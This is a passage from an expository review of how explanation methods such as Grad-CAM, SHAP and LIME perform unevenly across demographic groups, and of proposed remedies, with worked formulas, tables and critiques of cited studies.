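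The researchers also tried to group real photographs by skin tone, using a formula based on how light and yellow the skin is. They gave up because many photographs classed as dark were dark for other reasons, such as shadows, hair or the lesion itself. If they had compared heatmaps between these groups, they might have measured the effect of lighting.

The original network's accuracy was 84.8 per cent on the main test set but 64.0 per cent on 100 real photographs of lesions on darker skin. However, 37 of those photographs differed statistically from nearly everything in the training data, and not necessarily because of skin colour. The heatmap comparison used only the artificial backgrounds, so it doesn't show how heatmaps differ between real patients.

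### Faces from four ethnic groups

Fu and Damer (2022), in *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, compared Score-CAM heatmaps of white, Asian, African and Indian faces. Score-CAM relies on masking instead of gradients. They tested two networks on two photo collections, each with equal numbers of people from the four groups.

The average heatmaps were nearly identical for all four groups, and for men and women, but the networks' accuracy varied. When the larger network was set to wrongly match one in a thousand pairs of different people, it failed to match two photos of the same person in 5.7 per cent of cases for white people, 10.5 per cent for Indian people, 10.9 per cent for African people and 16.0 per cent for Asian people. Similar average heatmaps are therefore not evidence that a network works equally well for everyone.

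Fu and Damer then measured how much the heat varied within each group. For each point on the face, they calculated

$$\sigma_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(a^k_{ij}-\bar a_{ij}\bigr)^2}$$

where a is the heat at that point in photo k, ā is the group's average there, and N is the number of photos. If the heat on the chin is always 0.5 in one group, but is 0.3 in half of another group's photos and 0.7 in the rest, the averages are the same. The variation is 0 in the first group and 0.2 in the second.

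Compared with white faces, this measure differed most around the mouth, chin and forehead for African faces, the nose and outer corners of the eyes for Indian faces, and the cheeks and forehead for Asian faces. Between men and women, it differed most on the forehead and chin. Fu and Damer used the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so chance alone would always produce some difference. But the patterns were largely the same in both networks and both collections, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

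An earlier study of facial measurements found that the chin and mouth regions were among those that differed most between African Americans and white Americans. The paper presents this finding as support for its method, but it could also count against reading the heatmaps as evidence of bias. If a group's faces vary more in shape, or its photos vary more in pose and lighting, its heatmaps will probably vary more too, even if the network treats everyone alike.

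In face recognition, the network's errors involve pairs of photos, but each of these heatmaps explains a single photo, so they can't show which part of a face caused the network to mistake one person for another.

### Comparisons based on examples

In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) used Grad-CAM on a network that recognises eight facial expressions. They conclude that the network's attention was focused for light and medium skin, but more diffuse or misplaced for dark skin. They base this on a few example pictures, but whether the prediction was correct explains the differences between those pictures at least as well as skin tone does. For example, a correct prediction of fear in the dark-skinned group had its heat around the eyes, as expected, while a wrong prediction in the light-skinned group had scattered heat.

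The network was right only about 40 per cent of the time, and only 52 of the 2,864 test images showed people with dark skin, so few that a handful of unusual ones could change the results. The gap in the network's performance between skin tones also depended on how the researchers defined the groups. It was 0.05 when they sorted people by the formula that Attia and Mukherjee had tried, and 0.08 when they also took hue into account. The researchers acknowledge that Grad-CAM is coarse and may not capture how the network actually makes its predictions, especially for underrepresented groups.

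*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) looked at heatmaps from DeepFace, a face analysis program, and illustrated the results with 12 photos. When the program classified a face as male, the heat formed a narrow strip from the forehead to the mouth. When it classified a face as female, the heat was in different places and looked random. The study reports this pattern across its whole dataset.

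These heatmaps explain two different answers, though. Grad-CAM calculates its weights separately for "male" and "female", so the two heatmaps can differ even for the same photo. Making both heatmaps for every face would be fairer, because researchers could then separate the difference between men and women from the difference between the two answers.

*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) used a network that rates the attractiveness of celebrities' faces and averaged its heatmaps for the 64 highest-scoring faces in each of four groups, defined by age and perceived sex. The heat was mainly around the nose and mouth for young women and on the upper forehead for older men.

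The study describes these differences without measuring them. The network was also much better at ranking young women's faces than older men's, with average precision of 0.95 and 0.40, so the 64 older men probably include more faces that it scored too highly. Differences in hairlines might also explain some of the heat on the forehead.

Other studies include only part of what a proper comparison needs. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, a 2026 study of heart failure, measured a network's accuracy by race, age and sex, but used Grad-CAM only to check by eye that repeated training runs produced similar heatmaps. *MultiCaRe-Thorax* measured how much heatmaps overlapped with radiologists' boxes in 100 cases, but its records don't explicitly state patients' age, sex or race.

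Some research on "saliency" predicts where people will look in a picture, rather than explaining a network's decisions. Strauch, Hoogerbrugge and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency models perform best for women's and young adults' fixations*, tested such models using the eye movements of 1,600 people viewing one picture. The predictions were best for women and for people aged 18 to 29, but this doesn't show that Grad-CAM works better for women.

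### Covering the marked area

A deletion test can help show whether the network used the hot area of a heatmap. The researcher covers part of the image and records how much the network's score falls. If the network relied on the hot area, covering it should lower the score more than covering a cool area of the same size.

Selvaraju and colleagues ran such a test on everyday photographs, and an auditor could run it separately for each group. For each X-ray i, one would cover small patches one at a time and calculate the rank correlation ρᵢ between the heat in a patch and the fall in the score. The fidelity gap between men and women would then be

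$$\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i\in\text{men}}\rho_i-\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i\in\text{women}}\rho_i$$

where n_m and n_w are the numbers of men and women. Using ranks prevents the gap from arising just because the network's scores change more sharply for one sex.

A simpler version could test the pneumonia result directly. It would cover everything outside the lungs in images from patients whom the network classed as having pneumonia, then compare the change in the score with the heat in the covered area.

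| Heat outside the lungs | Fall in the score after covering that area | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More for women | Larger for women | The network relies more on areas outside the lungs in women |
| More for women | Same for both | The heatmaps exaggerate those areas in women |
| Same for both | Larger for women | The heatmaps hide a difference in what the network uses |

If the score rose instead, the covered area must have contained evidence against pneumonia, which Grad-CAM leaves out. Haupt and colleagues say that finding the cause of the gap they found would require masking regions, which they didn't do.

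The deletion test also has weaknesses. A grey patch makes an X-ray look unlike anything in the training data, and the effect could differ between men's and women's images. Researchers can reduce this problem by trying several kinds of cover, such as blurring the area or filling it with tissue from another patient of the same sex. The test can also miss evidence that appears twice. If pneumonia is visible in both lungs, covering one may hardly change the score, even though the network uses both. If pneumonia in both lungs is more common in one group, that group's heatmaps would seem worse.

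Small groups are another difficulty. If the correlations for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for 500 women would have a margin of error of about 0.03. For the 52 dark-skinned faces in *TrustSkin*, it would be about 0.08, so a modest gap could easily go undetected.

A method called occlusion also makes heatmaps directly from such measurements. *Fairness and Explainability in Chest X-ray Image Classifiers*, a 2023 master's thesis, compared several explanation methods with doctors' explanations and favoured an optimised form of occlusion, though agreement with doctors doesn't show that a heatmap reflects how the model reached its output.

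### What clinicians do with heatmaps

Heatmaps that are worse for one group can harm patients only if they affect what clinicians do. In a randomised study from 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases with the help of a model. When the model was systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that heatmaps helped clinicians notice a biased model. The study did not test heatmaps that were more accurate for some groups of patients than for others.

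There is less evidence from actual care. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, reviewed research up to March 2026 and found no prospective trial that directly compared outcomes around surgery when AI was used with and without explanations. One use they cover is predicting from a facial image whether a patient's airway will be difficult to manage. Commercial AI for this is already widespread, but they list the lack of an audit of Grad-CAM for fairness between groups as a barrier to using it well.

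Clinicians may not notice if heatmaps are less faithful for one group, because the dermatologists in the study by Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues usually agreed at least partly even with heatmaps that did not depend on the melanoma score.

It is also hard to predict which group would be harmed. If doctors distrusted a pneumonia diagnosis when much of the heat was outside the lungs, they would probably reject more correct diagnoses in women in the study by Haupt and colleagues, because women's heatmaps had less heat inside the lungs. But they might also catch more false alarms in women. The average share of heat inside the lungs was 16.3 points lower for false alarms than for correct diagnoses in women, and 12.9 points lower in men. The heatmaps may therefore have been at least as useful for spotting false alarms in women as in men, although the averages for false alarms are uncertain.

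## Tests of proposed remedies

Some proposed remedies change how SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM calculates an explanation. Others change the model so that the same method explains it more evenly across groups. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies by demographic group, and in several of those tests, gaps between groups shrank on one measure or dataset and grew on another.

### Handling correlated features in SHAP

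Conditional SHAP avoids the impossible records that made hourly pay look helpful to the minority applicant in the earlier example. In simulations, Aas and colleagues (2019) and Frye and colleagues (2020) found smaller errors for conditional SHAP, but they measured error by a standard that the other side of the dispute rejects. Neither team compared demographic groups in those simulations.

Newer software, including the shapr package and a 2026 method based on tabular foundation models, offers more ways to estimate conditional values. A smaller average error would not guarantee a smaller gap between groups. In the earlier calculation, an estimator that pooled everyone's correlations had an error nine times as large for a minority that made up a tenth of the data as for the majority. An auditor can check for this problem by estimating the correlations separately for each group and seeing which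 group's attributions change most.

Another remedy is to give correlated features one shared attribution instead of dividing credit between them. The Shapley formula also works when a "player" is a set of features, so SHAP can treat hourly pay and renting as one player. The table applies this to three examples from earlier sections.

| Example | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Joint attribution |
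|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicant: hourly pay, renting | +0.27, −0.45 | −0.09, −0.09 | −0.18 |
| Bank model: proxy, sex | 0.10, 0 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Minority member with a pooled correlation: used feature, unused feature | 1, 0 | 0.28, 0.72 | 1 |

In each row, the two versions of SHAP assign different values to the individual features but the same total to the pair, because the model has no other features. In a model with more features, the totals could also differ if the pair were correlated with the others.

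Joint attribution is less useful for finding discrimination, because the bank's auditor learns that sex and its proxy together added 0.10 but not whether the model uses sex. In the third row, the two features are correlated in the majority and unrelated in the minority. An analyst who merges them because they are correlated in the pooled data hides a distinction that is meaningful for the minority.

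### Comparing people with their own group

An analyst can also keep marginal SHAP but draw the background data only from the person's own group. For example, in the earlier linear model, income has a coefficient of b. Average income is 0 in the majority, which supplies 90 per cent of the records, and −1 in the minority. A minority applicant has an income of −0.5.

| Background data | Average income in it | Attribution of income, this applicant | Majority average | Minority average |
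|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.1 | −0.4b | +0.1b | −0.9b |
| The person's own group | −1 for her | +0.5b | 0 | 0 |

The attribution for her income changes sign between the two rows, and both values are correct. The first row compares her with everyone, and her low income is part of the reason she differs from them. The second compares her with her own group, most of whom earn less than she does, so her income counts in her favour.

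The group averages in the second row are zero by construction, so the gap of b between them disappears even though the model still scores the minority lower by b. For example, if a model takes 0.10 off every woman's score, an own-group background hides this completely. Each woman is compared only with women, so her attribution for sex is 0 instead of −0.05.

An own-group background does remove the impossible records. The minority applicant with hourly pay and a rented home gets 0 for both features, since everyone in her group has the same values and the same score of 0.40. But the overall average is 0.58, and the explanation no longer accounts for the difference of 0.18. Conditional SHAP solves the same problem without dropping that difference. An analyst who prefers the own-group version could show the missing part separately:

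$$\text{score}-\text{overall average}=(\text{score}-\text{group average})+(\text{group average}-\text{overall average})$$

For this applicant, the two terms are 0 and −0.18. SHAP's attributions explain the first, and she can see from the second that the model scores her whole group lower.

### Moving LIME's samples closer to the person

LIME's default samples lie mostly near the population average, so the obvious remedy is to draw them around the person whose prediction is being explained. The LIME package has an option for this, which works only when binning of numeric features is turned off. In the earlier debt example with ten features, default LIME gave the applicant deep in debt a coefficient of about −0.009, when the true slope was −0.20. With samples centred on the applicant and the same kernel, the coefficient is about −0.17. The coefficient for an applicant with average debt does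 not change.

Centring also makes a narrow kernel affordable. With n samples, d features and a kernel width of w, the effective number of samples becomes

$$n\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+w^2)^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

which doesn't depend on how far the person is from the average. For 5,000 samples, ten features and a width of 1, it is about 1,200 for everyone. Under the default sampling it was 265 for a person at distance 3 and only 3 for a person at distance 6. The 2018 tests by Laugel and colleagues, which did not compare demographic groups, likewise favoured moving the samples over tuning the kernel.

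Centring doesn't help when the model has learned a different rule for each group, because it shifts only numeric features. The package still draws group membership at random, so in the earlier working-hours example both groups would still get a coefficient of about 0.09, when the correct values are 0.10 and 0.02. Holding group membership fixed at the person's own value would give each group the correct coefficient, but the surrogate could then no longer measure the effect of membership itself. SHAP has the same limitation with an own-group background.

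Sampling from real records similar to the person's would also avoid implausible combinations of feature values, but it requires enough such records. If a minority group has 100 records, the 50 nearest are half the group, so they cover a much wider range than the 50 nearest would for someone in a majority group of 900.

The 2022 audit by Balagopalan and colleagues provides some indirect evidence from real records. Besides LIME, they fitted two kinds of global surrogate to these records, a small decision tree and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table shows, in percentage points, the gap between groups in how often each surrogate agreed with the neural network.

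| Records | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Law school | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

LIME's two large gaps are much smaller with global surrogates fitted to real people's records. These surrogates differ from LIME's in several ways, including that they can be nonlinear, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using real records. A global surrogate also doesn't describe how the model behaves near one particular person.

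### A fairness penalty for LIME

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, addressed the case in which one surrogate has to describe two groups that the model treats differently. In their illustration, the model gives a positive decision to majority members when a feature exceeds 5 and to minority members when it exceeds 6. The minority is 27 per cent of the population, and LIME put its boundary close to 5 for everybody. They proposed adding a third term to LIME's objective:

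$$\lambda\,\bigl|\text{gap}(f)-\text{gap}(g)\bigr|$$

Here f is the model, g is the surrogate, gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions, and λ is the weight of the new term. If the model's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, but the surrogate's is only 5 points higher, the penalty is 15. The gaps can be calculated from the artificial samples LIME generates around each person.

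The researchers tested the penalty on COMPAS with a three-layer neural network. They varied the number of LIME samples, plotted the average mismatch in the gaps with and without the penalty, and called the results promising. The penalty is designed to minimise this mismatch, so a fall was to be expected. They did not report how accurate the explanations were for each group, and accuracy can be poor even when the mismatch is low. For example, a surrogate that approves the right number of women but the wrong women has no mismatch. The penalty does not discourage such a surrogate, although LIME's ordinary loss does.

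Dai and colleagues offered the penalty as "a provocation to start the conversation". They also suggested that shallow decision trees might work better than linear surrogates, because a tree can split on group membership and then use both cut-offs. A year later, Balagopalan and colleagues proved that making the two gaps match is the same as making the groups' average signed errors equal. Errors can have equal averages and still be large, so the penalty can make the gaps match while leaving large errors.

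### Fitting the surrogate twice

Balagopalan and colleagues tested another remedy, Just Train Twice. It fits LIME's linear surrogate, finds the samples where the surrogate's predictions differ from the model's, and adds extra copies of those samples before fitting the surrogate again. This doesn't require group labels, but the researchers did use them to choose the settings that gave the worst-served group the highest fidelity.

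For neural networks, the gap between groups narrowed on three of the four datasets and stayed the same on the recidivism data. Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, at the lenient threshold of 0.1. Average fidelity hardly changed, so the method didn't narrow the gaps by making explanations worse for everyone. For linear models, the gaps were already small, and retraining made little difference.

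The result concerns only the gap in how well LIME ranks people. For the Adult network, retraining reduced that gap from 3.0 points to between one and two. The published comparison doesn't cover the 20.6-point gap in how often LIME reproduced that network's decisions. Retraining also doesn't move the samples. Extra copies of a badly fitted sample can pull the surrogate's line towards it, but if that sample lies far from the applicant, the line may not match the model's behaviour near her any better.

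For the decision-tree surrogate, the researchers tried the simpler method of oversampling smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not significantly reduce the gap on most datasets, and it considerably widened the gap for the linear model of intensive-care patients. These results are unsurprising because the worst-served group was often the majority.

### Remedies for heatmaps

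HiResCAM removes the error that Grad-CAM introduces by averaging gradients. Its 2020 tests used everyday photographs and chest CT scans and did not compare demographic groups. HiResCAM makes no difference in networks that use global average pooling, so it would not change the 3.9-point gap between men's and women's heatmaps in the pneumonia study by Haupt and colleagues.

A common colour scale corrects the distortion caused by rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum. In the earlier example, the lesion and the background had values of 10 and 3 in one image and 4 and 3 in another. Dividing both images by 10 gives 1 and 0.3 in the first, and 0.4 and 0.3 in the second. The background then has the same colour in both, and a reader can see that the network responded less to the second lesion. All groups need to share the scale, since a separate maximum for each group would bring the distortion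 back.

A common scale makes heatmaps harder to read. If one image in the collection contains a pacemaker with a value of 30, the first lesion drops to a third of full colour and the second to 13 per cent. Software could limit this by setting full colour at, say, the 99th percentile of all images' maxima. None of the comparisons between groups described earlier used a common scale, so its effect on real heatmaps of men and women, or of light and dark skin, is unknown.

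Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) found in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* that Grad-CAM heatmaps shift as images get blurrier. When a photograph of a man with a fish was blurred, the network still classified it as "fish", but the heatmap moved from the fish to the man. Training the network further on blurred images made its classifications more accurate but did not correct the heatmaps.

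Their method first trains a network on clean pictures and treats its heatmaps as correct. It then trains a second network on damaged copies of the same pictures, with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\omega_M L_{\text{heatmap}}+\omega_b L_{\text{damage}}$$

The second term penalises differences between the new network's heatmap and the one for the clean picture. The third trains the network to estimate how badly damaged the picture is, so that it can cope with any level of blur. In five simulation studies covering blur, colour shifts and night-time lighting, the network's answers improved and its heatmaps matched the clean ones more closely. In two user studies, people found the new heatmaps more truthful and more helpful.

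The researchers use "bias" to mean a systematic fault in the image, and they state that they don't mean social bias. They did not test demographic groups, but the method could matter for such groups if, for example, one group's X-rays more often came from hospitals with older machines.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the wandering heatmap shows which parts of the blurred picture mattered to the ordinary network's prediction. It may have accurately explained a network that had started to use the man. The remedy also copies whatever the first network does on clean pictures, so if that network wrongly uses breast shadows as evidence about pneumonia, the second one learns to produce heatmaps that agree.

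Attia and Mukherjee retrained their melanoma network on images with altered skin tones. This came closer to a test by demographic group, but the skin tones were artificial, and retraining changed the network's predictions as well as its heatmaps.

### Training a fairer model

If explanations differ because the model has learned different rules for different groups, a fairer model might be easier to explain equally well for each group. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to identify each person's group from the main model's predictions. The main model is trained to predict the outcome while making the group hard to identify. They then trained global surrogates to imitate the debiased neural networks, but did not repeat the test with LIME or SHAP.

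| Records | Surrogate | Gap in agreement, before → after | Gap in ranking, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | decision tree | 7.4 → 0.8 | 5.8 → 7.0 |
| | additive model | 7.3 → 1.5 | 5.2 → 1.4 |
| Intensive care | decision tree | 2.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 4.1 |
| | additive model | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 0.6 |

The gap in agreement fell in all four cases, but the decision tree's gap in ranking rose on both datasets. An auditor could therefore report success or failure for the same tree, depending on which gap they measured.

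The law-school result has another weakness. Debiasing reduced the difference between racial groups in predicted pass rates from 14 to 9 points. When the researchers reduced it further, to about 1 point, the network predicted that over 99 per cent of students would pass. A surrogate that always predicts a pass would agree with that network more than 99 per cent of the time, so the network is easy to imitate for every group. More uniform predictions may also explain part of the earlier fall in the agreement gap.

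Removing information about the group caused similar problems. When the researchers kept only law-school features that carried no information about race, each model made the same prediction for everyone, so the gaps were trivially zero. For intensive care, they kept ten features that carried little information about a patient's sex. The gaps in agreement fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, and the network still predicted deaths moderately well. However, gaps in ranking of up to 6.6 points remained for the decision tree. Only about 3 per cent of patients had a positive prediction, so a few cases could strongly affect the 6.6-point figure.

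Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, build the quality of explanations into training. They call an explanation good if hiding the feature it ranks first makes the model's answers less accurate. Unlike the fidelity measures in the earlier audits, this measure depends on the true outcome as well as on the model. They train a neural network to represent people with the same outcome similarly, whatever their group, both with all the features and with the most important one hidden.

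They measured two gaps between groups, one in the share of people whose explanations are among the best and one in the average quality of those best explanations. GraphLIME, a relative of LIME that learns from a person's nearest real neighbours, produced the explanations. The table compares an ordinary neural network with theirs, in percentage points.

| Records | Gap in share of good explanations | Gap in quality of good explanations |
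|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 |
| German credit | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 |
| Students, Portuguese | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 |
| Students, mathematics | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 |

Four of the eight gaps fell and four rose. Several changes are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 9 points for the quality gap on the German data. In the same runs, the difference between groups in positive predictions fell from 39.8 to 7.2 points, so the method made predictions more equal without doing the same for explanations. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is partly because they chose the final settings by an overall score that also rewarded accuracy. Their quality measure also covers only the best explanations in each group, so it would not reveal that many people in a group get very bad ones.

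### Methods from 2026

Later methods train models to meet other requirements on their explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, explain each person twice, comparing them once with the average man and once with the average woman who had the same outcome, and penalise the model if the two explanations differ. This resembles SHAP with group-specific background data, but the attributions come from integrated gradients. These multiply each feature's difference from the baseline, here the average man or woman, by the model's average slope for that feature between the baseline and the person.

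For a linear model, the attribution is the coefficient times that distance. The two explanations of one person then differ, before rescaling, by

$$w_j\,(b_j^{\text{women}}-b_j^{\text{men}})$$

for feature j, where w is the coefficient and b the group average. The group averages are fixed, so training can shrink this only by relying less on features whose averages differ. (The method rescales each explanation first, so it penalises changes in the relative importance of features.) It therefore changes how the model decides and leaves the explanation method as it was.

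On four datasets, the measured difference fell by about two thirds or more, and the model's predictions stayed about as good. On German credit, the difference fell from 0.190 to 0.066. The competing methods were not trained to improve this measure, so they were bound to look worse on it. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main comparison on COMPAS, the difference fell from 0.193 to 0.034. In a separate test of the method's components on the same data, it fell only from 0.030 to 0.023, so the untreated model in that test had a smaller difference than the treated model in the main comparison.

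Popoola and Sheppard also used their stability measure, GESD, to choose between models. They ran an evolutionary search over a neural network's learning rate, training time and decision threshold to balance accuracy, equal rates of positive predictions and equal stability of explanations. Logistic regression with reweighted training records, a much simpler method, had an equal or smaller difference in stability between groups on all four datasets. The difference was 0.01 for both models on German credit. On the Portuguese student data it was 0.03 for the network and 0.01 for logistic regression, and on the other two datasets it was 0.004 against 0.002 and 0.01 against 0.007.

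Popoola and Sheppard's *MESD* (2026) extends the approach to combinations such as race and sex together. Because such subgroups can be tiny, the method pulls each one's average stability towards the average for everyone with the same outcome. In a subgroup of n people, the subgroup's own average gets a weight of n/(n + λ). If λ is 30 and the wider average is 0.90, a subgroup of 10 with a stability of 0.60 moves to 0.825. This protects against false alarms from small samples, but it also shrinks a real gap of 0.30 to 0.075. The method then gives extra weight to the worst-served subgroups, but this only partly compensates because it uses the adjusted values.

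In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained a language model to detect hate speech, to predict which words human annotators had marked as the reason for their judgement, and to hide which of eight groups a post was about. The largest gap between groups in how well explanations matched the annotators' reasons narrowed substantially with both SHAP and integrated gradients. Stronger pressure to hide the group narrowed the gap further but made the classifier slightly worse.

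This gap measures how well the explanations agree with the annotators. Explanations can agree with people and still misdescribe the model, as the clinicians' reviews of heatmaps showed. Talukdar and colleagues trained the model on the annotators' words, so it may have learned to use them, but the study examined only plausibility, not fidelity.

### Can equal explanations hide unequal treatment?

The main objection to this work is that differences between groups' explanations sometimes accurately reflect the model. In the earlier example of a model that deducts 0.10 from every graduate of a women's college, a method that penalised differences between women's and men's explanations could get a perfect score by omitting the deduction from the explanations.

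The objection holds against any remedy that equalizes the content of explanations without changing the model, but not against remedies that equalize their accuracy. An explanation that shows the deduction to the graduates, and shows none to anyone else, is accurate for both groups. Better sampling for LIME or exact heatmaps would make real differences between the groups easier to see.

Dai and colleagues gave a useful form of this distinction in 2021. Let x be a person and x′ the same person with a different group membership. An explanation preserves the model's behaviour if

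$$E_{f(x)}-E_{f(x')}\approx f(x)-f(x')$$

If changing the group changes the score by 0.10, the explanations should differ correspondingly, and if the score does not change, they should be alike. The penalty for LIME follows the same principle, comparing the surrogate's gap with the model's gap rather than with zero.

Remedies that retrain the model are harder to judge. If training has really removed the deduction, matching explanations are correct. But training can also teach a model to produce explanations that look fair under one method, as Frye and colleagues did on purpose with marginal SHAP. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* reports that training brought the SHAP influence of the sensitive attribute to nearly zero, while accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 per cent over seven datasets. The near-zero influence alone could mean that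 the deduction was removed or only hidden from SHAP. The models' predictions also became more equal between groups, which is stronger evidence because one can check it without any explanation.

Zero weight on a sensitive attribute such as sex can even be a bad sign. Dai and colleagues point out that some methods for making models fairer deliberately use the sensitive attribute, for example to set different cut-offs for different groups. An explanation of such a model that gives sex no weight leaves out how the correction works.

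In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard try to avoid the objection by comparing the stability of explanations. They argue that explanations should differ between people because people differ, but that no group should get less stable explanations than another. This is more defensible than demanding equal attributions, but a milder form of the objection still applies. In the debt example, a faithful explanation changes sharply for people near the point where the deductions begin. If one group has more people near that point, its explanations should be less stable on average, and an engineer who forces the groups' explanations to be equally stable must either smooth the model or misreport it.

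### Interpretable models and published fidelity

A short scoring rule or a small decision tree is simple enough to read directly, so it needs no surrogate. The model is its own explanation, with perfect fidelity for every person and therefore no fidelity gap. An older argument for such models is that an explanation without perfect fidelity must be wrong for somebody. Balagopalan and colleagues build on this argument, adding that the errors can affect some groups more than others. Popoola and Sheppard reach a similar position in their survey, where they argue that post hoc methods will never be able to certify that a process is fair.

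Using a simpler model may reduce accuracy only slightly for tabular data. In the GESD experiments, the reweighted logistic regression ranked people about as well as the neural network on three of the four datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.69 against 0.72, 0.92 against 0.94, and 0.93 against 0.91. On the recidivism data it did clearly worse, scoring 0.93 against 0.99. The two models also used different fairness methods, so these differences may not be due to model complexity alone. For X-rays and photographs, there is no comparably simple substitute.

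A readable model can still predict less accurately for one group, as the linear model did in the simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues. People can still overlook a proxy's unfairness, as they did in the study by Goyal and colleagues.

For organisations that keep a complex model, Balagopalan and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity separately for each group and telling users about any gap. They add that closing the gap may be the wrong goal. If a surrogate matches the model's predictions for 96 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another, lowering the first figure would close the gap without helping either group. Choosing the explanation method that gives the worst-served group the highest fidelity avoids this.

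The choice of figure matters as much as the decision to publish one. Patel found that SHAP's attributions reproduced the model's output to within rounding error in all 3,240 explanations. A bank could therefore truthfully publish "100 per cent fidelity for every group" without revealing anything about which features SHAP had credited. For SHAP, a test that hides or alters features would be more informative. For LIME, the bank could publish both the agreement rate and the average signed error, so that readers could tell whether the explanations understate a difference in treatment.

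Results for small groups need a margin of error, because without one they look as certain as results for large groups. With 100 people and 80 per cent agreement, the 95 per cent margin is about 8 points either way, while with 900 people and 96 per cent agreement it is about 1.3 points.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) points out that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation but doesn't mention differences between social groups. The study tested five language models that turned SHAP results into written explanations and found significant disparities for all five. Withholding the protected attributes from the language model could remove some differences in tone and in which features the text mentioned. It did not remove the differences in accuracy, because the models sometimes wrote what one would expect a feature to do instead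 of what SHAP had found, and the feature values that prompted these errors were more common in some groups. A bank that sends applicants such text would therefore have to check the fidelity of both the text and the SHAP values behind it.
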